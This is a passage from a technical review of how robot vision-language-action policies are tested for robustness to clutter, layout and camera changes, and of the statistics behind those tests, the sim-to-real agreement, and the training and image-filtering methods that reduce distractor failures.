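The benchmark's main results table uses the smaller set. It lists an overall success rate of 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT, which matches the average of its seven category scores, weighted by the number of scenes in the final benchmark. The scores in Fei and colleagues' first analysis appear to come from the unfiltered candidates. With changed layouts, for example, OpenVLA-OFT scores 77.1% in that analysis and 74.2% in the final benchmark.

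If the first analysis did cover all 2,000 layout candidates, OpenVLA-OFT solved about 86% of the 475 that Fei and colleagues removed. Removing them lowered its score by only three points, so selection explains little of its poor performance in changed layouts. With changed lighting, its score rose from 85.8% to 88.7%. Removing easy scenes could not cause that rise on its own, so balancing the different kinds of lighting change probably altered the mix too.

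Filtering can also put the baseline policies at a disadvantage against newer ones. If four policies each have an independent 80% chance of succeeding in every scene, all four will succeed in about 41% of the scenes. If the developers remove those scenes and reuse the recorded results, each policy's success rate falls to about 66%. An equally good fifth policy, tested afterwards, would still score about 80%. Running the baseline policies again after choosing the scenes removes this bias. Searches for difficult scenes need the same precaution, since they select for failure even more strongly.

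### Points lost and share retained

A policy that succeeds 1% of the time can lose at most one percentage point. This floor effect can make a weak policy look robust. When Fei and colleagues moved the camera, WorldVLA's success rate fell from 79.1% to 0.3% and UniVLA's fell from 95.2% to 4.3%. WorldVLA lost fewer points (78.8 compared with 90.9) only because it started lower. It kept 0.4% of its original success rate, while UniVLA kept 4.5%.

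The share retained corrects for different starting success rates but becomes unreliable when those rates are low. A policy with a 1% success rate succeeds about twice in 200 episodes. If it succeeds only once after a perturbation, its share retained is 50%, but the difference could easily be chance. Morgan and colleagues therefore exclude tasks with a starting success rate below 10% from some averages. π0.5 averaged only 21.2% on their one-arm tasks and 12.6% on their two-arm tasks, even though it had trained on 100 demonstrations of each task.

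The same drop in success can look very different in percentage points than as a relative loss. Morgan and colleagues report that rewording the instructions lowered π0.5's success on the two-arm tasks by 24.0% in one passage and 63.6% in another. The smaller figure is probably in percentage points, averaged over tasks with a reasonable starting rate, and the larger one is the relative loss over all tasks. The 51.4% loss from randomised poses is almost certainly relative too. It is weaker evidence of a collapse than it first appears, because π0.5 lost about half of an already low success rate.

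The change in the failure rate may matter more than either measure to someone who has to clean up after a robot's failures. When Fei and colleagues changed the layout, OpenVLA-OFT kept 79% of its success, but its failures rose from 2.9% to 22.9% of episodes, almost eight times as many. Reporting the success rates before and after the change lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

### How many episodes a comparison needs

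Small tests leave a wide range of possible success rates. If a robot succeeds in 16 of 24 episodes, its measured rate is 67%, but the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 82%. This is the Wilson interval, which behaves well in small samples. For a measured rate p in n episodes, its limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Narrowing the interval to about five points either way would take roughly 340 episodes. That is easy in simulation but takes days on a real robot.

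In a small real-robot test by Fei and colleagues, a policy that had to pick up cookies succeeded 66.7% of the time in the original scenes and 33.3% of the time with changed layouts. The published scores are consistent with five attempts at each of three difficulty levels, or 15 in total. If the original rate also came from 15 attempts, the robot succeeded ten times before the change and five times after it. A difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 14% of the time even if the layout had no effect. The result is consistent with a large drop in success, but it is weak evidence on its own.

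Large simulated tests can also contain less information than their episode counts suggest, because fifty attempts at one task provide a lot of information about that task but little about others. Sawada and Kasahara account for this by resampling whole tasks when they calculate their intervals. In one comparison of 400 matched pairs of outcomes, their interval extends about 6.3 points either way. Treating the pairs as independent would give about 5.1 points, so the test was about as precise as one with roughly 270 independent pairs. The loss of precision is greater when a test has many episodes per task and few tasks.

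### Several changes at once

Most of these tests change one thing at a time, but a real kitchen may have an unfamiliar layout, different lighting and a slightly moved camera all at once. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with six kinds of change, separately and in pairs, running 2,000 episodes per condition. For a given pair of changes, let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both.

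They look at how the successes are distributed over these four conditions and calculate the covariance between the two changes. If S is the sum of the four rates, their formula simplifies to

Δ = (s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁)/S².

Δ is zero when the share of success retained under both changes together equals the product of the shares retained under each change alone. It is negative when the share retained under both is smaller than that product.

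For example, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of the original episodes, 71.75% with a changed layout and 39.10% with a changed starting pose for the arm. Multiplying the retained shares predicts

97.1% × (71.75/97.1) × (39.10/97.1) = 28.9%

with both changes. The actual rate was 24.4%, which makes Δ about −0.008. That number looks negligible, but the shortfall of 4.5 percentage points is about a sixth of the expected successes.

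The other combinations with a changed layout also fell short:

| Change added to the new layout | Success with that change alone | Predicted with both | Actual with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 82.1% | 60.7% | 57.2% |
| Background | 85.8% | 63.4% | 57.0% |
| Image noise | 71.5% | 52.8% | 44.6% |
| Camera position | 57.3% | 42.3% | 36.0% |
| Arm's starting pose | 39.1% | 28.9% | 24.4% |

The shortfall with lighting could be chance, but the other four are statistically significant, as are 12 of the 15 pairs that Fei and colleagues tested. Multiplying the results of separate tests will therefore tend to overestimate how well this policy performs in a room that differs in several ways.

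Average success rates don't show which episodes a perturbation changed. If a policy succeeds 75% of the time under each of two perturbations, it may fail from the same quarter of starting scenes both times or from different ones. Sawada and Kasahara therefore ran each policy from the same 400 starting scenes, first with each of six perturbations alone and then with all six together. The perturbations affect the camera, lighting, image quality, the arm's starting pose, the accuracy of its movements and the wording of the instruction. None adds a distractor or moves the target, so the results apply to layout only by analogy.

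An "emergent failure" is a scene in which the policy succeeds under each of six changes alone but fails when all six are combined. A "compensated success" is one in which it fails under at least one change alone but succeeds under the combination. At medium severity, 13.50% of OpenVLA-OFT's scenes were emergent failures and 13.75% were compensated successes. More than a quarter of scenes therefore had a different result under the combination than under the separate changes. Because the two kinds nearly cancelled, the overall success rates differed by only 0.25 points.

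For another policy, VLA-JEPA, 75% of failures under mild combined changes were emergent, meaning that the policy succeeded in those scenes when each change was tested separately.

Some of these surprises may come mostly from chance rather than from how the changes interact. Suppose a policy fails at random and succeeds 95% of the time in every scene and condition. It would pass all six separate tests in 74% of scenes and the combined test in 95%. About 4% of scenes would then count as emergent failures and 25% as compensated successes, although no perturbation had any effect.

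Sawada and Kasahara repeated the experiment for the three policies whose actions involve randomness, and the two rates changed by at most 2.75 points. But the rates would also be stable if failures were due to chance alone, so they would need to check whether the same scenes fail again. OpenVLA-OFT is not one of these three, so its results are harder to attribute to chance, but a tiny change in the image may still determine whether a borderline grasp succeeds.

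Floor effects are stronger when all six changes are combined. PredVLA, a very small policy, already failed almost completely when the instruction was reworded. It succeeded in at most 1.2% of scenes with all six changes, so the combined test could not reveal any additional weakness.

### Agreement with real robots

Simulated tests are useful for choosing between policies if they rank them in the same order as real tests, even when the success rates differ. Guru and colleagues checked whether the rankings matched for their task of picking up a target surrounded by clutter, comparing 1,000 simulated episodes per policy with 295 real ones. They ran MolmoAct2 on their own robot and took further episodes from RoboArena, a shared programme of real-robot tests, keeping only scenes with medium or heavy clutter.

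The five policies ranked in the same order in simulation and in reality, and the correlation between simulated and real success was r = 0.79. With only five policies, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.30 to 0.99, so the result is compatible with either no relationship or a near-perfect one. The matching order is better evidence, because two unrelated rankings of five policies would match exactly only 1 time in 120.

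Even the ranking of the policies is less certain than it appears. Each policy had 59 real episodes on average, which leaves its real success rate uncertain by up to 13 points either way. In simulation, DreamZero's 18.0% and MolmoAct2's 17.2% are too close to separate. The result supports using the simulator to tell strong policies from weak ones, but not to choose between two with similar scores.

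Morgan and colleagues made a different comparison, with one policy and many conditions. They trained ACT, a small network with no pretraining, on five real tasks and tested each under seven conditions, with 20 attempts per combination. Across the 35 combinations, simulated and real success had an R² of 0.49, so one accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Their best-fitting line is

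simulated success = 0.86 × real success + 15.1.

A real success rate of 20% corresponds to 32% in simulation, and 80% corresponds to 84%, so the simulator overestimated success most where the robot did worst. The relative effects of perturbations matched somewhat better. When success rates were divided by the rate without perturbations, the simulated and real figures differed by 12.3 points on average.

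With only 20 attempts per combination, sampling error would prevent a perfect match even if the simulator were exact. However, the seven conditions Morgan and colleagues list concern colour, lighting, object size and a missing instruction, not distractors or randomised poses, so their comparison supports simulation in general more than it supports simulated layout tests.

### Scenes in which several policies fail

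An average success rate also doesn't show whether different policies fail in the same scenes. The three policies that Guru and colleagues compared all succeeded in 38 of 1,000 scenes. If their successes were independent, we would expect 5.5 such scenes (or 4.4, using the published success rates). A chi-squared test on all eight combinations of success and failure gives a probability below 1 in 10⁵⁵ for such a pattern under independence.

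Using one policy as a backup for another would help, but less than it would if their failures were independent. In that case, at least one of the three policies would succeed in about 42% of scenes. Given the 38 shared successes, and assuming that scenes where exactly two policies succeed are at least as common as they would be by chance, the actual figure is at most about 35%. The best single policy succeeded in 18%.

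A mixture of easy and hard scenes would also produce this overlap, so it doesn't prove Guru and colleagues' suspicion that shared training data is the cause. Suppose a fifth of the scenes are easy, and each policy succeeds in 60% of those and 5% of the rest. Each policy would then succeed in 16% of all scenes, and all three would succeed in about 43 of 1,000 scenes, even if their training had nothing in common. To separate the two explanations, researchers could add a policy trained on different data and see whether it tends to fail in the same scenes.

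### Using AI models to judge videos

An AI model that could judge success from video would save people from labelling real-robot episodes by hand. Guru and colleagues tested four vision-language models on about 200 videos from each of three policies. Each model had to choose between success and four kinds of failure, such as touching the wrong object or touching nothing:

| Model | Correct labels, average over three policies |
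|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 51.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 45.2% |
| Molmo2 | 28.2% |

The best result for any single policy was 63.1%, by Gemini 3.1 on DreamZero's videos. Guessing at random among the five labels would be right 20% of the time.

The models' errors were systematic. When the gripper touched nothing, the models often reported a failed grasp, and Gemini 3.1 reported contact more than half the time. They also mistook successes for failed grasps, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 did this for more than half of DreamZero's successes. Judging only whether the robot succeeded is easier than choosing among five labels, but mistaking successes for failures would affect that simpler task too.

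A video judge can make many mistakes and still report a plausible success rate. Suppose a policy succeeds in 15% of episodes, and the judge misses half of the successes and counts 10% of the failures as successes. It would report a success rate of 16%, close to the true rate, but fewer than half of the episodes it counted would be real successes. If the policy improved to 60%, the same judge would report 34%. Researchers therefore need to check a sample by hand for each policy and kind of scene, because a judge that seems accurate for one policy may be wrong about another.

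### From an average to one home or factory

The success rate on a set of generated scenes is an average, so two policies with the same rate can have very different patterns of failure. At a 90% success rate, one policy might fail once in every ten attempts in every home, while another might always succeed in nine homes out of ten and always fail in the tenth, where trying again would not help. π0.5 came close to the second pattern in LIBERO-PRO, where it almost always completed some of the rearranged tasks and never completed others.

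The generator's mix of scenes may also differ from the buyer's. If the benchmark reports results separately for sparse and crowded scenes, a buyer can reweight them to match a particular kitchen. Reweighting can't help with anything the benchmark leaves out. For example, the simulator in Morgan and colleagues' benchmark handles only rigid objects, so it can't test policies on cloth or soft packaging. The simulator also doesn't capture some details of friction and contact, which could matter in a factory where parts have to fit tightly.

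A factory has one advantage over a home, because its layouts may vary little and workers can test the robot in exactly those layouts. If the robot completes 60 independent attempts without a failure, its failure rate under those conditions is probably below 5%, since a robot that failed 5% of the time would complete all 60 less than one time in 20. That result would no longer apply once someone moved the parts bin, changed the product or left a toolbox on the bench.

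## Training on varied scenes and filtering out distractors

A policy may fail in clutter because its training data contained little clutter, or because its design makes it bad at ignoring irrelevant objects. More varied demonstrations would help in the first case, while the second calls for a different network or a way to filter the policy's visual input.

Guru and colleagues suspect that the policies' failures in clutter come from DROID, the training data they all shared. The target had four or more objects near it in only 69 of the 396 episodes they sampled (17.4%), two or three in 41%, and one or none in another 41%. It had five or more in 9% of episodes, and at that level of clutter every policy had lost over half of its success. The counts use distances in the image, so an object well behind the target can count as near it, and real crowding may be even rarer.

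This evidence is circumstantial. DROID has tens of thousands of demonstrations, so even 17% of it is thousands of demonstrations in crowded scenes, and Guru and colleagues did not retrain any policy to see whether more of them would help. Separating the effect of the data from that of the network's design requires training the same network on different scenes, or different networks on the same scenes.

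### The same policy trained with and without clutter

*RoboPRO* keeps the network fixed. Its developers trained π0.5 on four sets of demonstrations and tested each version on the same 12 tasks:

| Training scenes | Demonstrations | Success, clean scenes | Success, cluttered scenes | Hard success, cluttered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 8,000 | 71.2% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| Cluttered only | 8,000 | 66.7% | 55.4% | 38.3% |
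| Half of each | 8,000 | 77.9% | 50.2% | 36.0% |
| Full set, half of each | 16,000 | 78.7% | 51.3% | 33.7% |

At the benchmark's usual 20 episodes per task, each success rate has a standard error of about three percentage points. With the same network and amount of data, replacing clean demonstrations with cluttered ones more than doubled the success rate in clutter. Much of the weakness in clutter therefore came from the kind of scenes the policy was trained on. It's unclear from the experiment which part of the cluttered demonstrations helped, since they contain both distractors to ignore and detours around them.

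Training on cluttered demonstrations only slightly raised the share of π0.5's successes that were free of collisions. When tested in clutter, 66% of its successes were collision-free after clean-only training and 69% after cluttered-only training, even though a collision-avoiding planner had produced every demonstration.

Policies trained on the same data can still differ in how well they handle clutter. Across all 80 tasks, three policies trained on the full set succeeded in 40% to 61% of cluttered episodes. They differ in both design and pretraining, so either could explain the gap.

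The same generator produced the training and test clutter, with the same range of densities. In one variation, the developers replaced the obstacles with unseen objects from a separate collection, and π0.5's success rate changed by less than one percentage point. That average includes clean scenes, which have no obstacles to replace, so the change in cluttered scenes could be almost twice as large. Even so, π0.5 does not seem to depend on recognising particular obstacles. This variation does not measure how well it would cope with a different way of arranging them.

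Rasouli and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on a real robot. To the 42 distractor-free demonstrations per skill that they had used to train π0, they added 45 with distractors on the table, then repeated their 216 tests:

| Outcome | Original training | With added distractor demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 47% | 65% |
| Hard success | 33% | 48% |
| Collision | 38% | 27% |
| Failed grasp | 29% | 23% |

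The rise in success is too large to be chance, but the fall in failed grasps could be. If every failed grasp also counts as a failed episode, the new demonstrations halved all other failures, from 24% to 12%, but helped much less with grasping.

The demonstrations with distractors also doubled the size of the training set, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data rather than the distractors. For a fair comparison, the baseline would have needed an additional 45 demonstrations per skill without distractors.

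The test scenes had new arrangements but the same types of distractor as the training scenes. Rasouli and colleagues doubt that collecting more data can be the only solution, because the gains were modest even under these favourable conditions. Their doubt is reasonable, but a single addition of 180 demonstrations is weak evidence about the effect of adding thousands.

### A second robot that rearranges the table

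Collecting varied demonstrations by hand is slow because someone has to rearrange the table between attempts. In WorldAug, Kabir and colleagues had a second robot do this. For each target, a person first specifies one demonstration by selecting the object and its destination on a screen, and checks the result. A fixed arm, the "Doer", then repeats the task and puts the target back in a new place each time. Between episodes, a mobile robot, the "Randomizer", adds distractors or moves those already on the table.

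For each of eight targets, the system recorded 60 further episodes. The first 23 varied only the target's position and the lighting. From the 24th on, the Randomizer added one distractor every three episodes until all 11 were on the table, and moved the existing ones in the episodes in between. The system plans a new path after each change, so the recorded movement fits the scene in the images. It can also make the arm approach slightly off target, so that the demonstrations include corrections.

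Kabir and colleagues trained π0.5 on three sets of demonstrations and tested it with the target in varied positions, using 24 episodes per condition:

| Training data | Success, no distractors | Success, 11 distractors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 demonstrations specified by a person | 8.33% | 4.17% |
| 184 automatic demonstrations without distractors | 45.83% | Not tested |
| 480 automatic demonstrations, most with distractors | 95.83% | 66.67% |

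With 11 distractors, the robot succeeded once after training on the smaller set and 16 times after training on the larger one. This comparison does not isolate the effect of variety, because the larger set has 30 times as many demonstrations. It also covers more target positions, lighting conditions and approach movements. Kabir and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing sets of equal size that differ in one respect at a time.

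The policy trained on 16 demonstrations could barely do the task on an empty table, so most of the rise from 4.17% to 66.67% probably came from learning the task itself. Distractors still lowered the better-trained policy's score by 29 percentage points. A test with distractors would have helped for the version trained on 184 demonstrations, which had learned the task to some extent but had never seen a distractor in those demonstrations.

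The pretrained network also mattered. MT-ACT, a policy that Kabir and colleagues trained from scratch on the same 480 demonstrations, succeeded in 29.17% of episodes with 11 distractors, less than half π0.5's rate.

All tests used the same table and 12 objects as training. Even so, π0.5 did badly when six distractors shared the target's colour. Kabir and colleagues propose using such failures to decide which scenes to collect next.

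The method saves human time rather than robot time. At one minute per demonstration, it requires an estimated human effort of about eight minutes instead of 488. Both robots must still perform every episode and every rearrangement, and the Randomizer can use only objects it can reliably pick up.

### Changes that the training set covers

Simulated demonstrations are cheaper, and Fei and colleagues produced more than 20,000 for LIBERO-Plus. They used them to fine-tune a version of OpenVLA-OFT that had trained jointly on LIBERO's four suites:

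| Change in the test scene | Success before | Success after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 55.6% | 92.8% | 37.2 |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | 10.7 |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | 8.9 |
| Arm's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | 8.6 |
| Instruction wording | 81.0% | 85.8% | 4.8 |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | 2.2 |
| Background | 92.3% | 93.9% | 1.6 |
| All test scenes | 68.1% | 79.6% | 11.5 |

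Camera changes make up only 16% of the test scenes but account for just over half of the overall gain of 11.5 points. Layout changes account for about 1.4 points. The training set varies the camera and adds distractors but does not move the targets, while the layout test includes both distractors and moved targets. Scoring these two changes separately would show whether training with distractors also helps a policy find a target that has moved.

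The same training set allows a rough comparison between better data and a better design. *MemoryVLA++* (2026) introduces a policy with a memory of earlier observations and a model that predicts future ones. It scored 73.1% without the LIBERO-Plus demonstrations, 5.2 points above OpenVLA-OFT, and 82.7% with them, a lead of 3.1 points. The extra data raised each policy's score by roughly 10 points, two to three times the gain from the change of design. The MemoryVLA++ scores are slightly high because its developers tested it on LIBERO-Plus every 10,000 training steps and reported the best result.

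Pretraining can also help, even when no demonstrations include the changes made in the test. *APT* (2026) pretrains the "action expert", the part of the network that produces movements. Its policy scored 80.1% with changed layouts, slightly more than OpenVLA-OFT did after its additional 20,000 demonstrations. The two policies differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, but it suggests that varied scenes may not be the only useful kind of training data.

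### Training on scenes that caused failures

A policy can also be trained on difficult scenes found by a search, without new human demonstrations. After Q-DEG's search, Zhao and colleagues kept the shortest successful attempt from each scene in which the policy had both succeeded and failed. They added a tenth of the original training data to limit forgetting, then trained the policy to imitate the combined data.

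The table gives success in the default and held-out scenes before and after fine-tuning on Q-DEG's scenes:

| Policy | Default scenes | Random search's scenes | CMA-ES's scenes | Q-DEG's scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8% → 89.6% | 29.2% → 48.7% | 27.9% → 29.8% | 54.8% → 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% → 93.8% | 56.3% → 78.1% | 45.8% → 75.8% | 47.2% → 69.1% |
| π0.5 | 98.4% → 95.6% | 77.4% → 88.1% | 55.0% → 58.0% | 38.0% → 81.8% |

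Every policy improved on all three sets of difficult scenes, sometimes only slightly, but also got worse at the default tasks. π0-FAST's failure rate on those tasks rose from 3.2% to 10.4%, which would outweigh the gains for a robot that mostly works in ordinary scenes.

The simulated test scenes all vary the same 25 numbers as the training scenes, so they contain new combinations of those values rather than new kinds of change. Even within that range, the improvement transferred unevenly. π0.5 gained 44 points in Q-DEG's scenes but only 3 in CMA-ES's.

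π0.5 gained much of the same benefit from wide random variation, without a search. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it on successful runs in scenes drawn evenly from the full permitted range, it succeeded in 71.7% of Q-DEG's test scenes, up from 38.0%. This approach was impractical for the other two policies because they rarely succeeded in such scenes, which left few successful runs to train on.

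Zhao and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real arm, which introduces a new kind of change. The robot had to move its gripper around the rim of the correct bowl but did not have to lift the bowl. Each version of the policy had 20 trials on each of two tasks. Most versions tended to stop at the same wrong places, while the one trained on Q-DEG's scenes went to the bowl more consistently.

An and colleagues tried a similar fix for failures that depend on the distractor's position. They found the squares where a distractor caused the most failures, then had people operate the robot by remote control to record successful demonstrations with the distractor there. Fine-tuning on these demonstrations cut the failure rate across the whole table from 27% to 4% for π0 and from 31% to 16% for π0.5. A second round of searching and training lowered π0.5's rate to 8%, but after a third it was 10%.

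These tests used the same distractor and benchmark as the training. On two other benchmarks, where the original π0.5 almost always failed, fine-tuning raised its success from 4% to 14% on VLA-Arena and left it at zero on VLABench. An and colleagues do not compare their method with fine-tuning on an equal number of demonstrations with the distractor in random places, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from targeting the blind spots.

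### Editing images and reducing signals

Another approach makes the policy less sensitive to distractors without recording new movements. *Improving Robotic Manipulation Robustness via NICE Scene Surgery* (2025) does this by editing the training images. Its program removes a distractor, replaces it with another object or changes its appearance, and leaves the target and the recorded movement unchanged. Any object it inserts must not conflict with that movement.

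The method edits images before training, so the robot runs at its usual speed afterwards. It requires computation to edit the images and a further round of training. A single demonstration can produce many images, but they all come with the same arm movement, so the method can't teach the robot to move around a distractor. WorldAug needs far more robot time per example, but it records a new movement when a distractor blocks the old one.

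*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) presents BYOVLA, a system that edits the robot's camera images while the robot is working. It looks for regions that are irrelevant to the task but influence the policy's output, and alters them as little as possible. In tests on real robots, distractors and unfamiliar backgrounds lowered success by up to 40%, and BYOVLA restored it almost to its original level.

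BYOVLA works with existing policies without retraining, but it needs extra computation during the task to find and edit distracting regions of the camera image. It also has to identify those regions correctly, because painting over the target would make the task impossible. If the table holds several look-alikes, the editing system has to solve the same recognition problem as the policy.

*DIVA* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) changes the signals inside the network instead of the picture. The paper adds its method to OpenVLA-OFT, which divides each camera image into small patches. The method compares the instruction's words with the patches and gives more weight to words that match a few patches well, such as object names. A small network then gives each patch a relevance score α between 0 and 1.

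DIVA multiplies the patch's signal by α before it enters the main network. If α is below 0.3, it also multiplies the signal in every layer by

1 − 0.5(1 − α).

For example, a patch with α = 0.1 enters at 10% of its normal strength, and each layer then reduces its signal to 55% of what it would otherwise be. Over several layers, these reductions can cut the signal by far more than half, although each layer also adds new information to it.

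DIVA learns the scores without labels for the relevant patches, by learning to reproduce the demonstrated movements with a penalty that pushes the average score towards 0.4. Without the penalty, it could rate every patch as relevant. Feng and colleagues switched DIVA on for the last 10,000 of 160,000 training steps, and it stays on when the robot runs, so it requires additional training and some extra computation at every prediction. They do not report how much it slows the robot.

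LIBERO-Plus tests DIVA on changes that were not in its training. DIVA scored 72.6% overall, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. With changed layouts, it scored 76.3%, compared with 74.2%. Its largest gain, 6 points, was with a moved camera, which has little to do with distractors.

These gains depend on the choice of baseline. Feng and colleagues trained one policy on all four LIBERO suites, but the 74.2% comes from a version of OpenVLA-OFT without that joint training. Fei and colleagues' jointly trained version scored 68.7% with changed layouts, and measured against it, DIVA's gain would be 7.6 points instead of 2.1. A LIBERO-Plus run of Feng and colleagues' own baseline would settle which figure is fairer.

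On a real robot, DIVA completed more trials than OpenVLA-OFT in every combination of task and condition, including scenes with unfamiliar objects near the target. Each combination had 25 trials.

Too much suppression hurts performance. When Feng and colleagues lowered the target average relevance score from 0.4 to 0.2, along with the threshold, success on standard LIBERO fell from 98.0% to 96.0%, below the 96.5% of their baseline without DIVA.

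### Obstacles that a filter hides

A vase between the gripper and a mug is irrelevant to the instruction "pick up the mug", but the arm still has to go around it. If a filter replaces the vase with a picture of empty table, the policy's input no longer shows that a detour is needed.

BYOVLA could be especially risky with a policy that avoids obstacles well. Such a policy changes its movement when a vase is in the way, so it is sensitive to that part of the image. If BYOVLA also classifies the vase as irrelevant to the task, it will select the vase for editing because the policy responds to it.

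NICE edits the training images but not the images the policy receives when the robot runs, so the risk comes from what the policy learns in training. If a demonstrator steered around a bottle and the program then removed the bottle from the images, the policy would learn from a detour with no visible cause. From many edits that change the objects but not the movement, it could learn that surrounding objects never matter.

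Feng and colleagues weaken signals rather than delete them, partly so that the policy retains information about obstacles. That reduces the risk, but DIVA can still give an obstacle a low score. It learns the scores from standard LIBERO demonstrations, which do not deliberately put obstacles in the robot's path, so little in its training would lead it to score them as relevant. Feng and colleagues report success rates but not collisions, so it is unclear how often low scores make the robot hit an obstacle.

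One solution is to filter only the images that the policy uses to choose and grasp the target, and give a separate safety system unfiltered images. The safety layer that Hu and colleagues added to π0.5 could be that system, because it has its own depth cameras. Comparing hard success with and without the filter in scenes with obstacles in the robot's path would measure how much protection the robot needs.
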